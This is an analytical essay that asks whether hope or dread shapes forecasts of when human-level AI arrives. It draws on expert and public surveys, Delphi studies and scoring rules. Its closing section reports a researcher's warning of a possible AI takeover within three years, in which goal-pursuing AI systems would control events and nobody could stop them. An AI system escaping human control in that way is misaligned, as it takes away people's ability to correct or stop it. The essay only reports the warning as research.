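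Researchers have already surveyed AI experts repeatedly, though not in quite this way. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey of people who had also answered one in 2016. Their combined 50% date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, but a combined date cannot show whether the hopeful people changed their dates less than the others did.

A newer panel could provide the individual data. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts, along with forecasters who have strong track records and members of the public. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, asked its members when AGI would arrive and whether AI's effect on the United States would be positive. Of the experts and skilled forecasters who took part, 264 had also completed the first survey nine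 months earlier, which asked how large AI's impact would be rather than how good. Repeating the 2026 questions with about 264 people would be enough to detect a correlation of about 0.17.

### Random assignment and payment

Experimenters could also vary what people have in mind when they make a forecast. A randomly chosen half of the participants might read about diseases that AI could cure, and the rest about livelihoods it could destroy. Neither text should contain evidence about how fast AI is improving, and both should be equally vivid, because simply paying attention to an event can make it seem more likely. If wishes affect forecasts, the first group should predict earlier dates.

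Field randomly assigned his experts one of four readings: three warnings about technology and an ordinary magazine article. Their opinions hardly changed. However, only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. Comparing two groups of that size would reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 0.85 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.2, the size Krizan and Windschitl found in contests between people, would take about 390 people per group. One of Field's readings also described a dramatic scenario in the near future, so even if it had changed the dates people predicted, the cause could have been its argument about timing rather than a change in what they wanted.

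Researchers could also randomly assign the form of the date question, as Grace and colleagues did. If hopeful people gave earlier dates when asked for a year but not when asked for probabilities, the result would resemble the card experiments. The wish might then influence which number people choose to write down more than what they believe.

Paying people for accuracy can help to separate belief from loose talk. Murphy and colleagues point out that earlier surveys usually paid a flat fee, if anything, whereas their panel also rewards accurate forecasts using proper scoring rules. These rules give people the best expected reward for reporting what they actually believe. A common one sets the penalty at (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If Vera believes an event has a 35% chance and reports 35%, her expected penalty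 is

0.35 × (1 − 0.35)² + 0.65 × 0.35² = 0.2275

If Vera reports 55% because it sounds more hopeful, her expected penalty rises to 0.2675. A researcher could base pay on this penalty for a random half of the forecasters and see whether the link between hopes and forecasts is weaker among them. But if the wish has already changed Vera's belief to 55%, she will report 55% and think she is maximising her reward.

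How forecasters are paid matters too. Witkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, warn that a contest with a single prize can encourage forecasters to take big risks instead of reporting what they believe. Someone competing against hundreds of others may do best with an extreme forecast that nobody else has made.

If forecasters are paid for accuracy, a forecast about 2060 can't be rewarded until then. Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by rewarding people for matching another group's forecasts instead of the eventual outcome. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews an experiment in which this worked almost as well as paying for real accuracy, and better than not rewarding accuracy at all. But it would be a poor choice for studying wishful thinking. Forecasters with unusual dates would earn more by guessing what others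 think than by reporting their own dates, so the differences between hopeful and wary people would shrink. If the whole group shared a wish, the payment would also reward forecasts that reflected it.

Questions with near deadlines let researchers check forecasts without a long wait. For example, they can pay people to forecast what AI will be able to do by the end of next year, and then check whether those who most wanted fast progress predicted too much of it.

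## Surveys that asked both when AI will come and whether it will be good

Several surveys have asked the same people when human-level AI will arrive and how good or bad it will be. Only one of them, a poll of 35 people at a conference, seems to have a published analysis of whether the two answers are correlated. The larger surveys offer indirect evidence, and the data needed for a proper test are available for one of them.

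### The Oxford poll

Sandberg and Bostrom collected responses from 35 people, about 41% of those attending, at a machine intelligence conference in January 2011. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 10% chance of existing by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150.

Sandberg and Bostrom calculated roughly 120 correlations, of which three remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests. None of the three linked early dates with good outcomes. The only one that involved dates showed that people who gave a later year for a 10% chance of AI also thought neutral consequences more likely, with a correlation of 0.8.

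Each person's probabilities for the five kinds of consequence had to add up to 100%, so anyone who gave less to neutral outcomes gave more to good or bad ones. The correlation therefore means that people who thought AI might come soon also expected it to matter. Many respondents gave substantial probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so they probably expected AI to matter but were unsure whether its effects would be good or bad.

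If wishful thinking drove the forecasts, hopeful people would give earlier dates and worried people would give later ones. Suppose one respondent gives AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2020, and gives the outcome a 45% chance of being extremely good, 45% extremely bad and 10% neutral. Another gives AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2060, and his figures for the outcome are 10%, 10% and 80%. Both consider good and bad outcomes equally likely, so hope cannot explain the 40-year difference between their dates.

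The survey form may have helped create the link, because it did not tell doubters to assume that human-level AI would exist one day. Interest in the subject could also contribute, because people who expect AI to transform the world have more reason to read arguments that it is close. The pattern also resembles the effect Vosgerau proposed, in which having a stake in an event, whether good or bad, makes it seem more likely, although other researchers could not reproduce his results.

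A few unusual respondents could account for much of the correlation. The middle half of the 10% dates fell between 2020 and 2030, but the latest was 2080. Suppose that for 32 of the 35 people, the dates were unrelated to the probability they gave to neutral outcomes, with standard deviations of 8 years and 10 percentage points. If the other three each gave a date 50 years later than the average of the 32 and a probability 60 points higher, the correlation for the whole group would be 0.76.

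The lack of a link between early dates and good outcomes is weak evidence against wishful thinking, because the poll was so small. The corrected threshold, about 0.04%, requires a correlation to be 3.53 standard errors from zero. With 35 people, the smallest correlation that passes is

tanh(3.53 / √(35 − 3)) ≈ 0.55

where tanh undoes the stretching by arctanh in the sample-size formula. If the true correlation between hopes and years to AI was −0.3, a poll of this size would have detected it only about one time in 25. Sandberg and Bostrom reported only the three correlations that passed, so a moderate link could be among the others. They advised readers to take the results with "a large grain of salt".

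One of the other two surviving correlations looks a little more like wishful thinking. People who thought an open-source project was likely to build human-level AI first also tended to expect an extremely good outcome (correlation 0.64). Enthusiasts for open-source software may have expected such a project to come first because they wanted it to. But they may equally have had reasons to think open development would be safer, in which case they expected a better outcome because of their forecast.

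The form also asked how likely IBM's Watson computer was to beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. These respondents were not wildly confident about AI in general, though a single event is little evidence about their biases.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* explains that the surveys ask both when AI will reach human level and how good or bad the consequences may be. For the 2023 survey, the largest, Grace and colleagues checked whether respondents' dates and expected outcomes varied with characteristics such as gender, region and seniority. They did not report whether respondents who expected human-level AI sooner also expected better or worse outcomes.

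In one of their group comparisons, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected human-level AI 11 years sooner than other respondents did. Their median probability for an extremely good outcome was 15%, compared with 10% for the rest. The more hopeful group therefore gave earlier dates, as we would expect from wishful thinking. But respondents educated in Asia also gave a higher median answer to a separate question about human extinction, 10% compared with 5% for those educated in Europe or North America. Regions also differ in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of hope.

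Grace and colleagues also compared about 200 respondents and found that time in the field had no significant effect on the dates they predicted. Researchers with longer careers are usually older, so this is a rough test of whether the wish to survive affects forecasts. The result is consistent with the near-zero correlation with age in the database of AI predictions, but a modest link could easily go undetected among 200 people.

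Anyone could run the missing test, because Grace and colleagues posted the anonymised answers online, including those from at least 1,640 people who answered both questions. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* also announced Adamczewski's free code for analysing the data.

An analyst could score the outcomes with the weights from 2 to −2 that *Forecasting AI Progress* lists for the same question in the 2019 survey. The analyst could rank respondents who gave probabilities instead of years by the probability they gave for the next 20 years, and so would not have to estimate anyone's 50% year. The average of the correlations from the two forms of the question would have a margin of error of about ±0.05.

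The data could also help separate hope from general confidence in AI progress. Each respondent forecast when AI would manage four narrower tasks, drawn at random from a list of 39 that included folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. Researchers could compare hopeful respondents' dates for these tasks with their dates for human-level AI. The survey did not ask about technologies other than AI, so this comparison could not rule out general optimism about technology.

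Even if the test found no link, people with unusually strong hopes could still be wishful. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when human-level AI would arrive. People who worked in industry were also underrepresented, at only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the 2024 round also probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

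Two smaller surveys also asked related questions. Field published correlations between experts' beliefs and their preferred dates for AGI, but not between those beliefs and their predicted dates. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about both timing and long-run impact. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and that 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity. It does not report how many respondents were in both groups. The 22.3% who thought AGI already existed gave no future date that wishful thinking could have shifted, though it could have affected whether they counted existing systems as AGI.

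### How wording changes the dates

AI Impacts has found a gap between the forecasts for all tasks and for all occupations in every round of its survey. In 2023, the gap was 69 years.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap in years | Median probability of an extremely good outcome | Median probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 20% | 5% |
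| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 10% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 10% | 5% |

In the 2024 survey the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio, so the gap was still 56 years.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions differ. They note that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations also came after respondents had forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles.

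These questions may also have made respondents think about their own careers. When naming jobs likely to be among the last automated, they most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics, and of the four occupations they had to forecast, they expected AI researcher to be automated last. People who would hate to lose their work to a machine have a motive to expect it to happen late. But researchers also know the difficulties of their own job better than those of a surgeon's, so they could give the same answers without wishful thinking.

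AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* had already found the 17-year difference between people who gave years and people who gave probabilities, a year before 2023. Their combined forecasts were 29 and 46 years.

Within a survey, these effects would not create a false link between hopes and dates, because AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, but they could hide a real one. Suppose that half the respondents answer about tasks and half about occupations, that dates within each half have a standard deviation of 26 years, and that the halves differ by 69 years on average. If an analyst pooled all the dates, a correlation of −0.2 within each half would shrink to −0.12. Comparisons between different surveys are riskier, since a hopeful group may give earlier dates than a worried one only because it answered an easier question.

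Comparing rounds of the same survey avoids most of the wording problem, but it does not reveal much about wishful thinking. Between 2016 and 2022, the median probability of an extremely good outcome halved, yet the forecast date for all tasks moved by only one year. By 2023, that date had moved 13 years earlier, while the median probabilities of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes had stayed the same. By the 2024 survey, it was another five years earlier, and the median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster had risen from 5% to 10%. Researchers as a group had come to expect AI sooner without becoming more hopeful about it. But ChatGPT and its successors gave everyone new evidence over this period, and hopeful researchers could still have given earlier dates than their colleagues in every round.

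### Three groups on one panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 questions also allow a comparison between the experts, members of the public and superforecasters (forecasters with strong track records) on its panel. Assuming the panel came to agree that AGI existed, the median year was 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts.

The institute reported all three groups' predicted dates for a narrower milestone. The research organisation METR measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, where length is the number of hours a human expert would need. Panel members predicted when an AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more.

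| Group | Median year for eight-hour tasks | Expect AI to be good for the United States over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2028 | 69.8% |
| Experts | 2030 | 57.5% |
| Public | 2037 | 42.0% |

The more hopeful a group was, the earlier the date it gave. Wishful thinking would produce this pattern, but it would also appear one time in six if hopefulness and dates were unrelated, because three groups can be ordered in only six ways.

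The groups also differ in much more than hope. Superforecasters were chosen for their accuracy and experts for their knowledge of the field. Either quality could lead people to both an early date and a favourable view of AI, without one causing the other. The public's late date may come mostly from how people extrapolate. When the survey opened, the best AI could handle tasks of about 1.5 hours, and the public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3 hours. If the length kept doubling at that pace, it would pass eight hours around the end of 2027. The public instead said 2037, perhaps because many people find it hard to extrapolate exponential growth.

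The pattern among individuals could even be the reverse. If the hopeful half of each group predicted a date two years later than the worried half, the two halves would predict 2029 and 2027 among superforecasters, 2031 and 2029 among experts, and 2038 and 2036 among the public. The group averages would still be 2028, 2030 and 2037.

Another problem is that the question about impact covers only the next 20 years. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 has little reason to think it will do the country much good by 2046, so she may answer that AI's effect will be neutral even if she expects it to be wonderful later.

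### Welcome and unwelcome changes in Sweden

A survey of the Swedish public allows a different comparison, between changes that most people would like and changes that most would fear. For *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults and received 1,026 completed responses between June and October 2024. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six changes, and those who said yes chose a period for it, from less than a year to more than 20 years.

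| Change | Expect it at some point | Expect it within ten years | Share of believers who expect it within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 83% | 57% | 69% |
| Much better living standards | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Much higher unemployment | 41% | 28% | 68% |
| Serious damage to democracy | 39% | 28% | 72% |
| AI doing all jobs as well as people | 28% | 13% | 46% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 34% | 10% | 28% |

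If wishes had a strong effect on these answers, people should have expected welcome changes more often and sooner than unwelcome ones. Medical breakthroughs fit that pattern, but people may have had other reasons to expect them. AI had already helped with medical research, and the survey period overlapped with a Nobel Prize for AI that predicts protein structures. Better living standards do not fit the pattern, because about as many people expected them as expected mass unemployment or damage to democracy, and those who expected better living standards tended to think they would come later.

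Respondents expected uncontrollable superintelligence to arrive last, which would make sense if people give later dates to events that frighten them. But it is also the most technically demanding change on the list, so people with no feelings about it would probably put it last too. Some respondents may not have thought much about these questions, since more of them expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI that could do every job. The question about jobs also resembles the one about occupations that leads researchers to give such late dates, and Fors Connolly and colleagues suggest that it made their respondents more sceptical.

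The correlations between people's dates for different changes are more informative. People who expected one change early tended to expect the others early too, whereas someone whose hopes were shaping her forecasts should expect medical breakthroughs early and damage to democracy late. The correlation between the dates for living standards and medicine, the two welcome changes, was 0.59, and so was the correlation between those for unemployment and democracy. The four correlations that paired a welcome change with one of those two unwelcome changes averaged 0.43. Much of the disagreement was evidently about how fast AI would change things, for better or worse.

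The slightly weaker correlations between welcome and unwelcome changes could reflect a small effect of hope, but one would also expect them if people simply associate related subjects with each other. Each correlation covers only people who expected both changes, so it excludes anyone hopeful enough to say that the unwelcome one would never happen.

Such people were common. When Fors Connolly and colleagues sorted respondents by which changes they expected at all, the largest group, 47% of the sample, mostly expected medical breakthroughs and better living standards but not the unwelcome changes. Another 42% mostly expected medical breakthroughs together with unemployment, damage to democracy and uncontrollable AI. Hope may therefore affect whether people expect something to happen more than it affects when they expect it, much as it affected yes-or-no predictions in the card experiments.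 But the researchers did not ask what people wanted, and a person can expect good things from AI because of the evidence. They also did not report whether the optimistic group gave earlier dates than the worried group for AI that can do all jobs, which would be a useful comparison because that change is neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

They did report how dates varied with age. If the wish to survive affected forecasts, older people should expect medical breakthroughs sooner than younger people do. The correlation was −0.07, which is in the predicted direction but too small to distinguish from chance. This is a weak test, because most people who expected breakthroughs put them within ten years, so only the oldest respondents would have needed an earlier date to benefit. A breakthrough also might not be one that would save them.

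Age was more clearly linked to when people expected two unwelcome changes. Older people expected both mass unemployment (correlation −0.13) and uncontrollable superintelligence (correlation −0.19) sooner. A wish to avoid disaster might explain this, but hope for a longer life cannot. If people place what they dread just beyond their own deaths, older people will give earlier dates for it. A 75-year-old can expect superintelligence in 25 years and still assume she will not live to see it, whereas a 30-year-old would have to place it more than 50 years away.

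Older respondents also rated their knowledge of AI lower, and people who rated their knowledge lower tended to expect superintelligence sooner. Adjusting for this only weakens the correlation between age and expected time to superintelligence from −0.19 to about −0.15. Older people may still have differed in other ways, such as how much they trusted new technology. The answers are also too coarse to show whether anyone placed superintelligence just after their own death, because everyone who put it more than 20 years away chose the same option.

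## Delphi studies that compared desirability with probability and date

Fors Connolly and colleagues asked the Swedish public what AI would change, but not how much people wanted each change. Researchers in foresight, the organised study of possible futures, often ask experts both questions. Their main tool is the Delphi survey, which RAND developed in the 1950s.

### How a Delphi survey runs

Schmalz, Spinler and Ringbeck (2020), in *Lessons Learned from a Two-Round Delphi-based Scenario Study*, list four features of the Delphi method: experts answer anonymously, they answer more than once, the organisers control what the experts learn about one another's answers, and the result is a statistical summary of the group's views. In their own study, people from airlines, airports and other transport organisations rated 17 statements about air travel in 2035 for probability, impact and desirability,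 using seven-point scales over two rounds.

Between rounds, experts see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. Because they are anonymous, they can change their minds without embarrassment. In a real-time Delphi, software updates the summary continuously, so experts can revise their answers at any time.

Organisers usually ask about desirability because planners want to know which futures to encourage. *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys* (Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues, 2021) describes it as one of the traditional questions, along with probability and impact. Delphi surveys have therefore produced, mostly unintentionally, a lot of data for testing wishful thinking. Each expert judges many developments, so an analyst can compare either experts or developments.

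### Six studies and a way to measure the bias

*Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed six Delphi studies. Participants gave higher probabilities to desirable developments than to neutral ones, and lower probabilities to undesirable ones. The gap narrowed as participants revised their answers, but did not always close.

Desirability had almost no effect on stated probabilities in the card experiments, but participants there knew the share of marked cards, and Delphi panels have no comparable figure to rely on. Even so, a link between desirability and estimated probability does not prove that the panels engaged in wishful thinking, because desirable developments may really be more likely. Experts may like electric buses because they are cheap to run, and cities may buy them for the same reason.

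Ecken and colleagues also proposed a procedure for measuring the bias after a survey is finished. Beiderbeck and colleagues followed it in a study of how COVID-19 would affect European football, and they explain that it adjusts the experts' probabilities according to their desirability ratings. The simplest such adjustment fits a straight line to the answers and estimates what each expert would have said if they had felt neutral about the outcome.

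Suppose four experts judge whether most hospitals will use AI to read X-rays by 2035. They rate desirability from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral.

| Expert | Desirability | Stated probability | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| B | 4 | 55% | 45% |
| C | 4 | 65% | 55% |
| D | 5 | 70% | 50% |

The best-fitting line rises by 10 percentage points for each point of desirability, so

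adjusted probability = stated probability − 10 × (desirability − 3)

The panel's average falls from 60% to 50%, and the range of the experts' answers narrows from 20 points to 10. Some of their apparent disagreement about hospitals may have come from differences in what they hoped would happen.

The adjustment treats the whole link between desirability and probability as bias. Suppose D is a radiologist who has used the software. She may both like it and expect it to spread because she has seen it work. Her 70% would then be the best-informed answer on the panel, and adjusting it would make it worse.

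This method also cannot detect a wish that everyone shares. If all four experts had rated the development 5, the line could not be estimated because their desirability ratings would not differ. Ecken and colleagues warn that decisions may suffer when a panel shares a strong wish. An analyst could use the slope from statements on which the experts' wishes did differ, but would have to assume that hope has the same effect on both kinds of statement.

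Beiderbeck and colleagues found the full procedure laborious because it requires a separate row of data for each person's answer to each statement. They recommend simpler methods, such as correlating desirability with probability.

### Why the bias might shrink between rounds

Desirability bias can shrink by the last round without the forecast improving. Winkler and Moser (2016), in *Biases in future-oriented Delphi studies*, argue that desirability bias affects people's first estimates and that other biases affect the revisions, including the bandwagon effect, in which people move towards the majority. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?*, a commentary on Delphi methods, warns that this effect can make agreement look stronger than it is.

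Suppose the four experts learn that their average is 60%, and each moves halfway towards it. Their answers become 55%, 57.5%, 62.5% and 65%. Each extra point of desirability now goes with a probability only five percentage points higher, so the measured bias has halved. But the panel's average is still 60%. If a dispassionate panel would have said 50%, wishful thinking still raises the group's forecast by ten percentage points.

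Feedback could also reduce the bias in a better way, by showing hopeful experts an objection they had missed. In that case the panel's average probability should fall for developments most members want. Organisers could test this by showing half the panel only the average and the other half only the arguments.

Beiderbeck and colleagues tried to limit the bias from the start by showing participants two arguments for and two against each statement, and by warning them about common biases.

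### Welcome and unwelcome changes at work

*What will mobile and virtual work look like in the future?* (Kauffeld, Tartler and colleagues, 2022) shows how large the gap between welcome and unwelcome developments can be. In March 2021, 108 people who worked at least partly from home rated the desirability of 35 scenarios for working life from −3 to 3. They also estimated, as percentages, how common each scenario already was and how common it would be in 2030.

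The table shows four technologies that were all rare in 2021, followed by averages for all the scenarios.

| Scenario | Desirability | Estimate for 2021 | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps to run virtual meetings | 0.9 | 6% | 56% |
| Employers monitor staff by webcam and screen recording | −2.9 | 8% | 27% |
| Algorithms evaluate performance without human involvement | −2.2 | 12% | 40% |
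| Virtual meetings hardly differ from live ones | 1.3 | 16% | 62% |
| Average of the 19 welcome scenarios | 1.5 | 35% | 67% |
| Average of the 16 unwelcome scenarios | −1.9 | 35% | 47% |

Participants thought the welcome and unwelcome scenarios were equally common in 2021, but expected the welcome ones to be 20 points more common by 2030. Across the 35 scenarios, average desirability correlated at 0.79 with the forecast for 2030 and only 0.10 with the estimate for 2021.

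Wishful thinking would produce this pattern, but many of the unwelcome scenarios are also side effects of working from home, such as overwork and loneliness, which employers can try to reduce, while many of the welcome ones are tools or arrangements that employers can choose to introduce. Comparing only the four rare technologies removes some of that difference, and participants still expected the welcome ones to spread further. However, an impartial forecaster might expect the same, because staff will resist webcam monitoring but not better meetings.

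Kauffeld and colleagues report that desirability correlated at 0.43 with the forecast for 2030 and at 0.33 with the estimate for 2021. These correlations seem to be across participants, not across scenario averages. If so, participants who liked the scenarios more also thought they were already more common, which cannot be a wish about the future. Perhaps some of them worked for companies where remote work was both widespread and pleasant. Only the increase from 0.33 to 0.43 may reflect something specific to forecasting, and it is small.

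### A European survey that found no link with dates

The results for predicted dates were different. *Probability and desirability of future developments* (Cuhls, Dragomir and colleagues, 2022) analysed a large survey that helped the European Commission plan its research programme Horizon Europe. The survey covered 147 statements about science, technology and research policy. For each one, respondents chose 2025, 2030, 2035, 2040, "after 2040" or "never", or said they did not know. They then supported their choice by selecting arguments from a list or adding their own. Later respondents could see every argument and how many votes it had received.

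Cuhls and colleagues found that the expected date of a development was related to how feasible the arguments made it seem. But statements that received more votes for arguments about their desirability were not expected any sooner. The researchers call this surprising but encouraging.

The lack of a detected correlation is some evidence against a strong effect of hope on forecast dates. If the comparison included all 147 statements, it would probably have detected a correlation of about 0.23 or stronger, had there been one. But the votes may not have measured hope very well.

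Respondents chose arguments to justify a date, and the desirability of a technology is not a reason to expect it by 2030. Surveys of this type also usually limit each person to two or three arguments, so a vote for desirability leaves fewer votes for anything else. If Kunda is right that people need reasons that would persuade a dispassionate observer, Vera would vote for the argument that brain scanning is improving quickly rather than the argument that uploading would save lives. Her hope would appear in the data as a belief about feasibility and strengthen the link between feasibility and early dates.

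Most Delphi surveys ask people directly how much they want a development, so researchers do not have to infer this from the dates people forecast, which may have other explanations. The direct ratings can still be inaccurate.

### Probabilities and dates

The two studies also measured expectations differently. Ecken and colleagues examined probabilities, which can show small changes in belief. The European survey's answers were much coarser, particularly for distant events. Vera's forecast of 2055 and her dispassionate forecast of 2070 would both have counted as "after 2040", so the survey would not have detected her 15-year shift.

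Answers of "never" can even make hope appear to delay a technology. Suppose four people predict 2030, four predict 2040 and two say "never". If an analyst leaves out the last two, the average date is 2035. Now suppose hope persuades the two doubters that the technology will arrive some time after 2040, which the analyst counts as 2045. The average becomes

(4 × 2030 + 4 × 2040 + 2 × 2045) / 10 = 2037

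The panel has become more hopeful, yet its average date is two years later. If the survey had asked how likely the technology was ever to arrive, the same change of mind would have raised the panel's estimate. Hope may therefore affect probabilities clearly without affecting average dates as clearly. The Swedish survey suggested something similar, since many people expected only the welcome changes to happen at all.

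### People and statements

Cuhls and colleagues compared statements with one another, whereas the procedure from Ecken and colleagues uses each person's own ratings. Comparing statements can miss a bias that divides the panel the same way on every statement. Suppose half the panel is hopeful about every development and always predicts 2030, while the wary half always predicts 2040. Every statement then has the same average date, 2035, and the same number of hopeful supporters. A comparison of statements would find no link between desirability and date, even though hope has made half the forecasts ten years earlier.

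The result also depends on which statements the organisers choose. *Expectations and assumptions for the future in the Work Programme 2021-2022* (Warnke, Gutknecht and Könnölä, 2023), a later Delphi survey for the European Commission, asked experts when 56 statements would come true. The experts considered some of the goals worthy but not entirely realistic. They broadly agreed that Europe should end the threat from antibiotic-resistant bacteria, but tended to expect this after 2050 or never. They expected Europe to lead the world in research on cultural heritage by 2030, if it did not already. Leading in this research is much easier to achieve, though few people would want it more than an end to untreatable infections.

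Questions about policy can reverse the usual pattern. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, surveyed 29 experts on European AI policy in mid-2024. The experts thought that the most desirable policies, such as giving citizens a greater say, were less likely to happen. The panel in *Drugs foresight 2020* similarly thought it very desirable but unlikely that faster legislation would greatly reduce the number of designer drugs. It also expected new synthetic drugs to become much more common, which it did not want.

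Wishful thinking could still have raised these experts' estimates. An expert who strongly wants citizen panels might give them a 30% chance when a colleague with the same evidence would say 15%. Both would count as pessimists, but wishful thinking would have doubled the first expert's estimate. Policy experts also have a reason to call for reforms they think governments are neglecting, so the reforms they want most may tend to be unlikely.

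Comparing statements can therefore suggest strong wishful thinking or its opposite, depending on the subject. The European survey may show no link because a real bias was offset by the greater difficulty of the most desirable goals.

### Newer surveys with suitable data

Delphi studies published since 2024 seem to have collected the answers needed to test for wishful thinking more often than they have run the test. Mangelkramer (2024), in *Options for making responsive future strategy to foster sustainability transitions*, asked 21 experts on German farming and food to rate the desirability and "probability" of 15 changes. Desirability had a five-point scale. The "probability" scale had four periods of about a decade, from 2022–2032 to 2055–2065, followed by "never". This treated a late date as a low probability, although an expert can be almost certain of a change that will take forty years.

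Mangelkramer wanted to find changes that were desirable but improbable, or undesirable but probable, so that planners could respond to them. Three such changes went forward to a final round. Wishful thinking would lead experts to rate desirable changes as probable and undesirable ones as improbable. Mangelkramer selected the three changes because they did not fit this pattern, so they cannot show how common wishful thinking was. Measuring that would require each expert's answers on all 15 changes.

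*Forecasting the future of smart hospitals* reports a real-time Delphi that could help explain why Ecken and colleagues found a bias and Cuhls and colleagues did not. Experts estimated the probability of eight developments by a fixed date and the expected year of 15 others, with answers ranging from five to 25 years ahead. They also rated the desirability of all 23. An analyst could check whether the experts who most wanted each development gave it a higher probability or an earlier date than the other experts. If hope affected only the probabilities, the form of the question would be a likely explanation for the conflicting findings, though the two sets of developments might also differ in other ways.

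A much larger Delphi on AI cannot be used in this way because it included no welcome outcomes to compare with the unwelcome ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Westerman and colleagues, 2026) had 272 experts rate the probability and severity of 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. If the experts gave the most severe harms low probabilities, they might be avoiding a frightening thought, or they might believe that disasters are rarer than minor harms.

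### Experts who know the most

Some experts may be optimistic about a technology because they are closely involved with it, whether or not they want its benefits. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, used technology Delphi surveys from Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998 to compare experts by how well they said they knew each subject. Those who claimed more knowledge were more optimistic. Among those who rated their knowledge highest, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration.

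Tichy attributes the optimism to the experts' involvement and to their underestimating how hard it is to implement an innovation and get people to adopt it. An engineer may know exactly how a device works but have little idea how long hospitals will take to buy it, so she could underestimate the delay even if she didn't care whether they bought it.

The experts' optimism was strongest for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones, which gives some support to this explanation. With ordinary innovations, there is less doubt about whether the technology will work, so more of the remaining uncertainty is about adoption, which Tichy thinks specialists misjudge. If wishes were the main cause, one might expect optimism to be strongest for the most pioneering ideas, because they leave the most room for interpretation.

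Other parts of the result look more like hope or self-interest. The experts in business were the most optimistic about economic leadership as well as about whether the innovations would be realised, but people can know how to build a product without knowing who will profit from it. Governments also use such surveys to set research priorities, so experts have a reason to make their own field sound promising even when they answer anonymously.

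As with the AGI researchers, the specialists' optimism may simply reflect better knowledge. The only way to find out is to wait and see what happens, which foresight researchers rarely do. Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019), in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, returned to a study of medical devices after five years. They found technologies that had fallen short of the experts' forecasts, but also successes that the experts had missed. They attribute both kinds of error to cognitive and motivational biases. Optimism about every device would explain the failures but not the missed successes, though the experts could have been too hopeful about their favourites and dismissive of the rest.

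Involvement and desire are especially hard to separate among people who work on ways to avoid death. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) surveyed 22 people who work in biostasis, the attempt to preserve people in the hope that future medicine can revive them. They were recruited through the speakers at a biostasis conference and those speakers' professional networks. The researchers warn that practitioners are likely to be optimistic because they chose the field and have a financial interest in it. Some may also want biostasis for themselves, which would give them the same wish to survive as Vera.

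Professional interests can also discourage optimism. The same study notes that researchers who depend on funding may be reluctant to say that a problem needs no more research. They could therefore want a technology badly and expect it soon, but still have a reason to describe it as unfinished.

A Delphi survey could help to separate the effects of desire and involvement by asking specialists how much they want each development and how closely they work on it. Among equally involved specialists, those who want a technology more should give earlier dates if desire matters, and the same dates as the others if only involvement matters.

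## Forecasters who fear early AI, and how recent forecasts have scored

Some specialists do not want the technology they work on to arrive soon. Some people who give the earliest dates for powerful AI think it may kill them. If their wish for survival or a good future affects their forecasts, it should make their dates later.

### Early dates from people who dread them

Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on people's ratings of its answers, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. On 9 November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to the transcript in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them. He added that an AI accident was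 the most likely cause of death for most people in the room.

Christiano said he had no quantitative model of the risk and that any number would be a subjective opinion. He thought the chance of a takeover would be something like 50% if developers built AI as fast as they could. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. These figures are also indirect forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, since a takeover requires AI capable of one. If AI that capable would take over at most half the time, a 15% chance of a takeover within three years implies at least a 30% chance that such AI arrives in that period.

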